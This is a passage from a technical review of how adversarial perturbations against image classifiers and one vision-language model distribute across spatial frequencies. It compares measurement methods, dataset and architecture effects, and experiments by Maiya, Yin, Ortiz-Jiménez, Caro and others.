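Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, skipped the perturbation and analysed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. They averaged this gradient over the three colour channels, took its Fourier transform, and squared the magnitude of each coefficient to get its power. They then left out the zero frequency, grouped the other coefficients into rings by their distance from it, rounded to a whole number k, and computed each ring's share of the total:

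P_k = (power in ring k) / (power in all rings).

The network's Fourier sensitivity is the average of these shares over the data. The method works because the Fourier transform, with suitable scaling, preserves lengths and angles. By the chain rule, the transform of the loss gradient is then also the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. Each entry of the transformed gradient therefore measures how steeply the loss changes as one adds a little of the corresponding wave to the image.

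Because the shares always sum to one, Fourier sensitivity doesn't measure the gradient's overall size. Multiplying the gradient by ten leaves the shares unchanged, so a fragile network and a robust one can have the same Fourier sensitivity. Averaging the colour channels also hides some directions. If the loss rises with red and falls equally with green at every pixel, the two effects cancel in the average.

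| Method | Search for the worst perturbation | Distance from the image | Result for the checkerboard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier heat map | None | Fixed by the chosen norm | About 50% errors at the highest frequency, none elsewhere |
| Band-restricted attack | Within the band and the budget | Up to the budget | With an L2 budget of ε, errors on all images with scores smaller than 32ε if the band includes the highest frequency, otherwise none |
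| Band margin | Within the band | As far as necessary | Score divided by 32 if the band includes the highest frequency, otherwise infinite |
| Fourier sensitivity | Only the steepest direction at the image | None | All power at the highest frequency |

The methods find the same weak frequency bands in this classifier because it is linear. Their results can differ if rounding the score masks its gradient. The shares P_k then become zero divided by zero, and DCT-PGD fails just as ordinary PGD does. The heat map hardly changes because it is computed from the predictions alone.

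### Energy that leaves the band

Taking the sign of a band-limited gradient puts energy into other bands, because it turns a smooth wave into one with sharp edges, which contain higher frequencies. In the 4×4 example, every row of the L∞ step is α times (1, 1, −1, −1). Its DCT has 85% of its energy in the permitted wave and 15% in the finest stripes across the image. On a large image, a square wave has about 19% of its energy at three, five and higher odd multiples of its basic frequency.

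Maiya and colleagues point out that their L∞ perturbations are therefore not strictly confined to the chosen band, unlike their L2 perturbations. They kept the sign operation so that the method would work with AutoAttack. High frequencies may therefore contribute to the success of a "low-frequency" L∞ attack, especially against a network that is very sensitive to them.

Filtering the perturbation again removes the leak but can push some pixels over the budget. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, using L∞ attacks that project the perturbation into the target band at every iteration. Projecting the step in the example gives rows of α times (1.21, 0.50, −0.50, −1.21). If α is the whole budget, the outer columns exceed it by 21%, and clipping them would cause another leak. Scaling the whole pattern down to α times (1,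 0.41, −0.41, −1) keeps it within both the band and the budget.

Another solution is to change the attack's budget. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that limits the size of each Fourier coefficient instead of each pixel change. This controls the frequencies directly but allows large changes to single pixels. On a 32×32 greyscale image, if all 1024 waves reach their limit and peak at the same pixel, that pixel changes by 32 times the limit on each coefficient.

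L2 attacks can also add frequencies outside the chosen band at the end, when they must clip any pixel values below 0 or above 1. Clipping individual pixels has this effect for the same reason that taking the sign does.

### Larger bands give an attacker more freedom

A band with more coefficients offers more ways to fool the network, even if the network isn't especially sensitive to that band. Fawzi and colleagues' result for random subspaces gives a baseline. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the margin in a random S-dimensional subspace of D dimensions is about √(D/S) times the full margin, because the subspace contains on average a fraction S/D of the squared length of w. The 8×8 squares used on CIFAR-10 contain 64 of 1024 coefficients, so a random subspace of that size would have about four times the full margin. A margin four times the full margin in one of these squares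 is therefore not evidence that the network is especially robust there.

An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues can be used to check this factor. They generated 100-dimensional data in which a single direction separated the two classes, and measured margins along that direction and in a random three-dimensional subspace. The rule predicts that the margin in the random subspace will be larger by a factor of √(100/3), or 5.8. For logistic regression, which is linear, the median margin was 2.5 along the separating direction and 12.1 in the random subspace, a factor of 4.9. For a network with ten hidden layers, the medians were 2.5 and 27.9, a factor of 11. The prediction was fairly close for the linear model but too low by a factor of about two for the deep network.

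The squares all have the same number of coefficients, so margins in different bands are comparable. The number of coefficients in a ring varies with its distance from the centre. On a 32×32 image, the ring at distance 1 has 8 coefficients and the ring at distance 15 has 84. If a gradient had equal power at every frequency, their shares would be 0.8% and 8.2%. A Fourier sensitivity that rises towards high frequencies therefore need not mean that the network is more sensitive to individual high frequencies. Dividing each share by the number of coefficients in its ring would correct for this.

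The number of coefficients varies even more across octave bands, because each band covers twice the frequency range of the one below and has about four times as many coefficients. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) merged its two lowest octaves, which together run from 0 to 3.5 cycles per image, because they contained so few coefficients. Merging them makes the estimate for the lowest band less noisy, but the bands still have unequal numbers of coefficients.

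*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) controlled for band size by comparing a mask that kept an n×n block of low-frequency DCT coefficients with one that kept the same number of coefficients chosen at random. If the low-frequency attack does better, the size of the search space can't be the reason.

### Strength, visibility and the choice of attack

Even when experiments use equal bands, their results may not be comparable if the noise strengths differ. *The Shape of Events* measured ImageNet accuracy under random noise confined to one band at a time, and found that halving the noise strength made the accuracy drops roughly a hundred times smaller. A network that looks insensitive to a band in one paper may therefore look fragile in another that used stronger noise.

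Perturbations with equal norm can also differ in how visible they are to a person. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gave the noise in every band the same variance, so each band changed the pixels by the same amount. It also compared adding noise with removing a band from the image. At the same variance, the added noise was easier to see because it has the same character across the whole image.

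The way researchers normalise a spectrum can also bias the result. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) divided the change in each DCT coefficient by the same coefficient in the original image. Suppose a photograph has a coefficient of 10 at a low frequency and 0.1 at a high one, and an attack changes both by 0.05. The relative change is 0.5% at the low frequency and 50% at the high one. This measure can make almost any perturbation of a photograph look high-frequency.

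The spectrum of a perturbation depends on the attack as well as the network. PGD follows the gradient, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of its perturbations closely resemble the Fourier sensitivity of the network under attack. Other attacks can exploit other weaknesses. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compared attacks on an image's pixels with attacks on the magnitudes or phases of its Fourier coefficients. The phases determine the positions of the waves that make up the image. The pixel attack was the strongest against two convolutional networks, but the phase attack was the strongest against most of the vision Transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Measuring only the pixel attack's spectrum would therefore not have revealed the perturbations that fooled those Transformers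 most easily.

The ranking of the networks also changed with attack strength. Under FGSM, one small Transformer was more robust than both convolutional networks when the typical pixel change was below about 2.5/255, but about as vulnerable as they were for changes of 4.5/255 to 8/255.

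## Do adversarial perturbations concentrate in high frequencies?

For most networks, experiments since 2019 contradict the view that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise, though they partly support it for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "High-frequency" here means fine detail in the image, not fast change in the network's output. Many researchers held this view for several years. If it were correct, a test could concentrate on the finest patterns, and a defender could protect a classifier by blurring its inputs.

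### The case for high frequencies

A typical adversarial perturbation, magnified until it is visible, looks like coloured grain, and people notice faint grain less easily than broad patches of light and shade. According to Maiya and colleagues, researchers supposed that perturbations had to lie at high frequencies because people didn't see them. Early defences seemed to confirm this. Gaussian blur weakens the high frequencies in an image, JPEG compression stores them coarsely or discards them, and both had some success against attacks at first.

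Maiya and colleagues object that most of these experiments used CIFAR-10, and they doubt that the defences work as well on larger photographs. They add that the obvious control, removing the low frequencies, would not work because it also removes most of the information about the class, so accuracy falls whichever frequencies the perturbation occupies.

The most direct evidence for the high-frequency view came in 2020 from *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, which analysed four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images. Three of the attacks, including FGSM and PGD, use gradients, and the fourth only queries the network. All four changed the middle and high frequencies most. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.15 per pixel (about 38/255), nearly five times the usual 8/255.

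The same paper has a mathematical argument that attackers should prefer high frequencies. For any perturbation δ,

Σ |δ(i)| ≥ |δ̂(0)|,

where the sum runs over all pixels and δ̂(0) is the zero-frequency Fourier coefficient. Changing the overall brightness therefore forces a certain total change in the pixels, and the paper concludes that an attacker who wants to keep this total small should leave the low frequencies alone. But the same inequality holds for every other coefficient. Each δ̂(k) is a sum of the pixel changes multiplied by complex numbers of magnitude 1, so it can never exceed Σ |δ(i)| either. The bound gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another.

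The experiment has a problem too, because it used the relative measure that can make almost any perturbation of a photograph look high-frequency.

### A flat spectrum

Yin and colleagues had already measured absolute changes in 2019. They ran PGD on every test image, kept the perturbations that caused an error, and averaged the magnitudes of their Fourier transforms. For an ordinary network, the average was spread roughly evenly over all frequencies. The perturbations were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. (Adversarial training changes this and moves the perturbations towards low frequencies.)

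A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency still looks like fine grain, because few frequencies are low. On a 32×32 image, only 49 of the 1024 frequencies have at most three cycles in each direction, so they contain about 5% of the perturbation's energy. Most of a perturbation's energy can therefore lie outside the low frequencies even if the attack doesn't favour high ones.

### Why removing high frequencies doesn't make a network robust

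This also explains how blur and JPEG could look promising and then fail. Suppose a linear classifier for 32×32 images responds equally to all 1024 frequencies, so the best perturbation for a given L2 budget is spread evenly across them. A defender adds a filter that keeps only the lowest 256. The perturbation loses three quarters of its energy, and its effect on the score falls to a quarter of what it was. But an attacker who knows about the filter can spend the whole budget on the remaining 256 frequencies. This doubles the perturbation's strength at each of them and brings the effect back up to half. Doubling the budget as well would restore the full effect.

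An attacker usually has that much budget to spare against an ordinary network. In detection experiments by Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, AutoAttack almost always succeeded on ImageNet with a quarter of the usual perturbation budget.

Yin and colleagues made a similar argument from their heat map. Single-wave perturbations caused many errors in their ordinary CIFAR-10 network at all but the lowest frequencies, even without a search for the worst case. They therefore predicted that an adversarial search among low frequencies would find errors easily.

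In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Zhang, Luo and colleagues ran searches of this kind on ImageNet. Their attack, F-PGD, masks the Fourier transform of the gradient at each step, much as DCT-PGD masks its cosine transform. They also retrained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on photographs with all frequencies above ten cycles per image removed. Forcing the network to rely on low frequencies made it more vulnerable to attacks on them. The retrained network classified 52.0% of such photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after an attack confined to the remaining frequencies, while the ordinary network kept 31.1% accuracy under an attack on those frequencies.

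Yin and colleagues saw a milder form of the same trade-off with corruptions. A CIFAR-10 network they trained with a low-pass filter on its input became more accurate under every type of noise and blur, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 82% under fog and from 82% to 69% under contrast changes.

Filtering also lowers accuracy if the defender doesn't retrain the network. Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all frequencies above a cutoff from CIFAR-10 test images and gave them to an ordinary ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. Its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 78.1% with a cutoff of 11 cycles and to 24.9% with a cutoff of 7.

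### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different answers

Maiya and colleagues suspected that the high-frequency view was based largely on results from CIFAR-10. In 2021 they compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (64×64 photographs in 200 classes) and ImageNet. They attacked each network with DCT-PGD, one frequency at a time, using L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two datasets.

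High-frequency attacks did the most damage to the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but low and middle frequencies mattered most on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked sixteen wider bands with a masked version of AutoAttack. They found it again when they ran unrestricted PGD and measured how strongly the network's highest class score responded to each frequency in the perturbation. The contrast between the datasets remained when they repeated this with L2 attacks and with VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

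In another experiment, without attacks, Maiya and colleagues deleted randomly chosen frequencies from one quarter of the spectrum during training, then tested the finished network on complete images. They trained 36 networks per dataset, one for each combination of four bands and nine deletion rates. Deleting 90% of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Even very high deletion rates in the highest band made little difference, except on CIFAR-10.

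These figures show how much a network needs a band to learn the classes, not how easily small changes in that band can fool it. But they fit the attack results and make it less likely that those results are a quirk of DCT-PGD.

Maiya and colleagues also measured how much a network's output changes when one frequency is removed from the image, a method from *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*. The 2020 paper used it on CIFAR-10 and concluded that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from high frequencies to low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found that ordinary networks already relied mainly on low frequencies. Since both papers used the same measure, this disagreement comes from the dataset.

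Visibility is also a weak argument. Maiya and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on the larger photographs, though they showed examples rather than testing viewers.

Image size could explain part of the difference between datasets. A 32×32 photograph can hold at most 16 cycles of vertical stripes across its width, while a 224×224 photograph can hold 112. A pattern with 14 cycles is therefore near the top of the range on CIFAR-10 but only an eighth of the way up on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the larger photographs before training. They report that the difference from CIFAR-10 remained, but they show it only through averaged spectra, so it is hard to judge how much of it remained.

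In 2023, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, are most sensitive to low frequencies, whereas CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks are most sensitive to high ones. They found a similar pattern when they added single waves to the test images, a method that doesn't depend on gradients. The SVHN network made most of its errors at low to middle frequencies and the CIFAR-10 network at middle to high ones. Image size can't explain this difference, since SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are both 32×32 pixels. SVHN networks may be more sensitive to low frequencies because digits differ mainly in their overall shape.

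### Perturbations follow the network's own sensitivity

Krishnamachari and colleagues tested the link between a network's Fourier sensitivity and the spectrum of PGD perturbations by training networks to be sensitive mainly to low, middle or high frequencies. To do this, they added a penalty to the training loss for gradient power outside a chosen frequency range. PGD perturbations against each network shifted toward the frequencies that network was sensitive to. For example, they concentrated in the middle frequencies when the network was trained to be sensitive to those.

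The three CIFAR-10 networks were still usable classifiers, with clean accuracies of 87.1%, 90.6% and 93.5%, compared with 94.9% for ordinary training. Comparing these networks gives better evidence than comparing datasets, because the images and the architecture stayed the same while the sensitivity changed. Gradient attacks are not inherently biased toward any frequency band.

The high-frequency sensitivity of CIFAR-10 networks may well be consistent with the flat spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured on the same dataset, although the two results appear to conflict. The outer rings contain more frequencies, so even a flat spectrum would give a Fourier sensitivity that rises with frequency.

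Ring size matters on ImageNet too, where the networks responded to a wide range of frequencies, most strongly to those in the middle. Since the rings keep growing beyond the middle, the power per frequency must peak there or lower. That matches the low and middle bands that Maiya and colleagues found most damaging.

### How little of the spectrum an attack needs

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the ordinary MobileNetV1 through narrow rings of frequencies. Without an attack, it classified 73.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The number of frequencies in each ring below is estimated from the ring's area.

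| Distance from zero frequency (cycles per image) | Frequencies in the ring | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | about 700 | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | about 2,100 | 4.8% |
| 30–45 | about 3,500 | 5.2% |
| 45–60 | about 4,900 | 5.1% |
| 60–75 | about 6,400 | 3.6% |
| 75–90 | about 7,800 | 3.0% |
| 90–105 | about 9,200 | 3.9% |
| 105–120 | about 8,800 | 6.8% |

Attacking any one of these rings is enough to ruin the network's accuracy. The lowest ring contains only 1.4% of the frequencies in a 224×224 image, which may explain why the network looks least vulnerable there. Relative to the number of frequencies attacked, this ImageNet network was more vulnerable at the low end. Attacks on all frequencies up to 25 cycles (about 2,000) left an accuracy of 5.0%, while attacks on all frequencies from 125 cycles upwards (about 5,000) left 23.3%.

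F-PGD uses sign and clipping operations, as other L∞ attacks do, and these can leak energy into other bands, which may cause some of the damage in the low rings. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second version, F-PGD-L, which drops both operations and instead fixes the average size of the pixel changes in each step. Its perturbations stay within the band, but they are easier to see at low frequencies.

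The results also depend heavily on the cutoff for "low" frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues cite an earlier finding that low-frequency attacks do not easily fool ordinary ImageNet networks, which seems to conflict with the results of Maiya and colleagues. In the F-PGD experiments, accuracy was 65.5% under attacks on frequencies up to 2 cycles, 50.6% up to 5 cycles, and 5.0% up to 25 cycles. An experimenter could therefore report either result on the same network by changing the cutoff.

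In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked images using F-PGD-L with ε = 3/255, then tested how networks classified them with only part of the spectrum present. The networks still recognised many images from the low frequencies alone, but their confidence in the correct class collapsed as higher frequencies were restored. Attacks on a low band disturbed the whole spectrum, while attacks on a high band hardly affected the low frequencies. Zhang and colleagues think this stability of low-frequency features explains why blurring sometimes works.

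Part of that asymmetry follows from the method. A low-pass filter with a cutoff below 105 cycles entirely removes a perturbation that contains only waves of 105 to 120 cycles, whereas a perturbation of 0 to 15 cycles survives almost any low-pass filter. The stability that Zhang and colleagues observed is therefore partly due to the attacks targeting frequencies outside the low band. Their retrained networks show little stability when the attack targets the low band.

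### Convolutional networks and Transformers

Architecture also makes a difference, but experimental results conflict on the direction of its effect. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked four convolutional networks and three vision Transformers on CIFAR-10, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. They then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing width and measured accuracy at each width.

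The convolutional networks had nearly the same accuracy on attacked and clean images when the filter passed only low frequencies. As the filter widened, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero. The Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones when the filter passed only low frequencies, and the gap grew quickly as it widened. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harmful part of a perturbation lies at middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks and at low and middle frequencies for Transformers. They saw similar curves on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with FGSM, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

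They also exchanged frequencies between clean and attacked images for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the middle and high frequencies of the attacked images again caused most of the harm. This test is a useful addition because a low-pass filter removes part of the photograph along with part of the perturbation, whereas the exchanged image still has a full spectrum.

Both experiments analyze completed attacks. They show which frequencies carried the damage from an unrestricted attack, but not how much damage an attacker could do within a given band. This limitation matters because Chen and colleagues use the experiments to advise that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Even when the attack didn't account for the filter, the best filter left about 60% of the CIFAR-10 images misclassified. An attacker who adapts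 to the filter should cause even more misclassifications.

The result for Transformers conflicts with measurements by Krishnamachari and colleagues, who found that a vision Transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Among their convolutional networks, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while ResNet18 was sensitive across the spectrum, though less so to high frequencies. So neither Transformers nor convolutional networks have a fixed band of frequencies to which they are sensitive.

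One study measured gradients on ImageNet, and the other filtered finished attacks, mostly on small photographs. Image size may also have contributed. The standard ViT-B/16, one of the three Transformers in the 2025 comparison, takes 224×224-pixel images. Enlarging a 32×32 photograph to that size puts all its original detail in roughly the lowest seventh of the frequency range, so fine features on CIFAR-10 would count as low-frequency for the Transformer. Testing both architectures on the same images at the same resolution, with attacks confined to each band, would separate these explanations.

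### A vision-language model

In February 2026, *Same Answer, Different Representations* tested PGD attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, using 400 multiple-choice questions from SEED-Bench. With a budget of 8/255, unrestricted PGD succeeded in 81.25% of cases, low-frequency PGD in 79.00% and high-frequency PGD in 82.25%. All three attacks changed about 95% of answers.

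The two bands differ by 13 questions out of 400, which is within the range of chance, so there is no sign that high frequencies matter more for this model and this budget. Random noise changed about half of the answers whether it contained low frequencies, high frequencies or all of them.

That last figure also limits what one can conclude. A model that changes half its answers under random noise is unstable under almost any perturbation, and when attacks nearly always change the answer, one band cannot do much better than another. A smaller budget, or a measurement of the smallest successful perturbation in each band, could still reveal a difference between bands that is not visible at 8/255.

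## Why do image classifiers use high-frequency patterns?

Gradient attacks exploit the frequencies a network is sensitive to, and there are two explanations for why some networks are sensitive to fine detail. ("High-frequency" refers to spatial frequency, except in the last experiment below.) One is that fine patterns in the data help to predict the label, so networks learn to use them during training. The other is that convolutional networks, because of their small filters, may respond to fine patterns more readily than other architectures do. Researchers have tested the first explanation by changing the images while keeping the network the same, and the second by doing the reverse.

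Both explanations rest on the assumption that attacks target the frequencies a network uses to classify. Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*. For each CIFAR-10 image, they trained a mask that kept as few frequencies as possible while a small ResNet still classified the image correctly. They trained another mask on the attacked image, keeping as few frequencies as possible while the network still made the same mistake. For the PGD attack, the two masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.49, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no overlap, but this varied widely between images. The result is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it, because some similarity is expected when the original and attacked images are almost the same.

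### Fine detail predicts the label

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at 12 cycles per image and gave both parts to a ResNet-18. They show eight test images for which the network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible. These examples show that the network can rely on fine detail, but not how often it does, because Wang and colleagues selected them.

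Wang and colleagues derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from images that a network classifies correctly but whose low-frequency part it labels differently. Removing the fine detail from such an image changes the network's label, so the network cannot be robust on that image under any budget that permits the removal. The argument is valid, but it doesn't cover smaller budgets, and deleting everything above 12 cycles may well change some pixels by more than 8/255.

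They also trained networks on only one part of the spectrum and tested them on complete images, with these results:

| Cutoff (cycles per image) | Accuracy after training on frequencies up to the cutoff | Accuracy after training on frequencies above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks in the last column were trained on images without low frequencies but tested on images full of them. This mismatch, rather than a lack of information in the fine detail, may explain why their scores were close to the 10% that guessing would give.

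Yin and colleagues avoided the mismatch in 2019 by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, their networks reached about 50% accuracy using only detail so faint that the researchers had to rescale it to make it visible. With an extreme low-pass filter, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. Fine detail also predicts labels on CIFAR-10. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass copies of the images, and it correctly classified 57% of the high-pass test images, which contained only the 16×16 block of DCT coefficients with the highest frequencies.

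Yin and colleagues thought this nearly invisible detail was probably related to a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that some imperceptibly perturbed images contain features that help a network generalise. That work popularised the idea of "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can alter. On this view, an adversarial perturbation adds real evidence for the wrong class, but people don't notice it. Faint detail is an obvious candidate because a small perturbation can overwrite it. Non-robust features need not be high-frequency, though, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that this line of work doesn't establish what the features are or how networks build decision boundaries from them.

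### Small kernels have broad spectra

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The architectural explanation starts from the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, which implies that a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow frequency band. This is easy to check for a kernel with three weights a, b and c on a row of 32 pixels, if we treat the ends of the row as joined. The kernel multiplies a wave with u cycles by

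a + bz + cz², where z = e^(−2πiu/32).

A quadratic has at most two roots, so the kernel can completely block at most two of the 32 frequencies. Blurring the row by averaging three neighbouring pixels still leaves the finest stripes with a third of their amplitude. A kernel as wide as the row could block any combination of frequencies.

Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, tested whether kernel size affects what a network learns. They trained small networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3×3 to the full 32×32. They then measured the high-frequency share of the energy in each network's overall weights, which for a linear network are the weights of the single linear function its layers compute together. The share fell as the kernels grew, and kernel size made more difference in networks with three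 hidden layers than in those with one. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, adversarial perturbations against small-kernel networks also had higher frequencies than those against full-kernel networks, but this did not hold on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (a set of small clothing images).

The uncertainty principle explains only part of the bias towards high frequencies. It implies that a small kernel has a broad spectrum, but not that the spectrum favours high frequencies. It also doesn't explain the effect of depth. Three 3-pixel kernels in a row act like one 7-pixel kernel, which has more freedom to block high frequencies, yet depth strengthened the bias.

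The bias toward high frequencies seems to need both small kernels and shared weights. As a control, Caro and colleagues trained "locally connected" networks, which have equally small kernels but learn separate weights for each position in the image. These networks had less energy at high frequencies than convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights everywhere.

An earlier version of the work, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* by Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), includes a more direct test. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image that identified its class, and confined the pattern to low, middle or high frequencies. All the networks were linear, and most classified about 41% of ordinary test images correctly. With the low-frequency pattern, every network scored nearly 100%. The other two patterns separated the architectures:

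| Linear network | Middle frequencies, 1 hidden layer | Middle frequencies, 3 hidden layers | High frequencies, 1 hidden layer | High frequencies, 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small kernels | 50.0% | 94.2% | 53.6% | 98.5% |
| Convolutional, full-size kernels | 41.0% | 39.8% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 44.4% | 47.4% | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 41.5% | 46.4% | 41.4% | 41.2% |

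A fully connected linear network can represent any linear function of the image, including the one that scored 98.5%, but it didn't learn that function in training. This is good evidence that architecture affects which of the available patterns a network learns. The experiment can't show which band is easiest to learn, because the pattern was a thousand times stronger in the low band than in the high one.

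Architecture had much less effect on whether attacks succeeded. PGD fooled all 18 CIFAR-10 networks at least 99.7% of the time, including the fully connected ones and several vision Transformers. Perturbations against the Transformers had lower frequencies than those against a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy, and dividing the image into larger patches lowered the frequencies further. The spectra of a network's weights and its perturbations were fairly weakly correlated, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.50, although one might expect them to match closely for a linear model. The sign step in L∞ attacks probably weakens the correlation because it spreads energy into other frequencies.

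Many convolutional networks also shrink the image between layers by keeping only every second value, and this gives fine patterns another way in. On a row of 32 pixels, a wave with 13 cycles and a wave with 3 cycles have the same value at every second pixel:

cos(2π · 13 · 2j/32) = cos(2π · 3 · 2j/32) for every whole number j.

After the reduction, later layers can't distinguish the 13-cycle wave from the 3-cycle wave, an effect called aliasing. Fine stripes can then affect parts of the network that normally respond to broad shapes, even if the network has learned nothing from the fine detail in its training images. Blurring before the reduction helps, but a small kernel leaves some of the fine pattern and weakens the broad one. The three-pixel average reduces the 13-cycle wave to 22% of its amplitude and the 3-cycle wave to 89%. How much of the fine pattern gets through in a real network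 depends on its learned weights.

### Swapping low and high frequencies

The 2020 experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues test the data explanation most directly. They trained a deep network on an artificial dataset with one useful direction and 99 that contain only noise, then measured its margin, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful direction and 102, about forty times as large, in a three-dimensional subspace orthogonal to it. When perturbations could use all 99 noise directions, the median margin fell to 12.4, still about five times the margin along the useful direction.

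The margins in useless directions are finite because the training set is finite. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show this for a linear classifier that takes one gradient step on N examples. Every example pushes the weight on the useful direction the same way, so that weight grows in proportion to N. The pushes on a noise direction mostly cancel, so its weight grows only in proportion to √N. More data therefore makes the classifier less sensitive to noise relative to the useful direction, but never completely insensitive.

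Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful in real photographs, so one study measured margins in frequency bands. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were roughly even across the spectrum. Other convolutional architectures gave similar curves for each dataset, which suggests that the curves depend on the data, but the features these architectures share could also explain the similarity.

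To separate the effects of architecture and data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each image's DCT coefficients in both directions, which swapped low frequencies with high ones. A uniform grey image, for example, becomes a checkerboard that fades towards the edges. They then trained new networks on the swapped images. If the architecture determined which band is weak, the small margins would have stayed at low frequencies. On MNIST and ImageNet, they moved to high frequencies along with the information. On CIFAR-10, the swap made little difference because the margins were already even across frequencies.

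This is strong evidence because the swap changes little else. It only reorders the coefficients of an orthonormal transform, so the L2 distance between any two images stays the same. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the margins are "necessarily caused by the information present in the data", which is right about the difference between the ordinary and the swapped networks. But all of these networks were convolutional, so the experiment can't show what another architecture would learn from the same images. Caro and colleagues varied the architecture. The swap experiment also doesn't settle the cause for CIFAR-10, where the use of fine detail is clearest.

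The swap leaves some signs of an architectural effect too. Since it preserves all distances, a learning method that ignored the layout of the pixels would do equally well on both versions. The convolutional networks didn't always:

| Dataset and network | Measure | Ordinary images | Swapped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | Clean accuracy | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Clean accuracy | 93.0% | 91.2% |
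| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | 76.2% | 68.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | 54.9% | 42.3% |

The ImageNet gap is hard to interpret because the researchers stopped the swapped run after 68 of the planned 90 epochs (passes through the training set) and did not tune the settings for any swapped dataset. The gap in robust accuracy is more interesting because two other architectures had similar gaps of about 15 points, under an L2 budget that the swap does not affect. Convolutional networks seem to make better use of information in its ordinary, mostly low-frequency form, which would be unexpected if small kernels simply favoured high frequencies.

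### Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead removed the fine detail from the training images, keeping only the lowest 16×16 block of DCT coefficients in each, and trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch. Its estimated margins at high frequencies became large, reaching at least 5.05 in the highest band for 95% of test images, about ten times RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 89.7%, compared with 93.0% after ordinary training.

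So DenseNet-121 loses most of its sensitivity to fine detail when its training images contain none. This also suggests that aliasing was not a major cause of that sensitivity, since the network shrinks the image between layers whatever data it trains on. Like Zhang and colleagues' retrained ImageNet network, the version trained without fine detail may still be easy to attack at low frequencies.

The sensitivity can also disappear with further training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the network that classified 57% of high-pass CIFAR-10 images correctly and trained it for 30 more epochs on low-pass images only. Its accuracy on high-pass images fell to chance (10%) and its high-frequency margins grew, even though training on low-pass images did not penalise the old boundaries at high frequencies. After another 30 epochs with both kinds of image, accuracy recovered to 59%.

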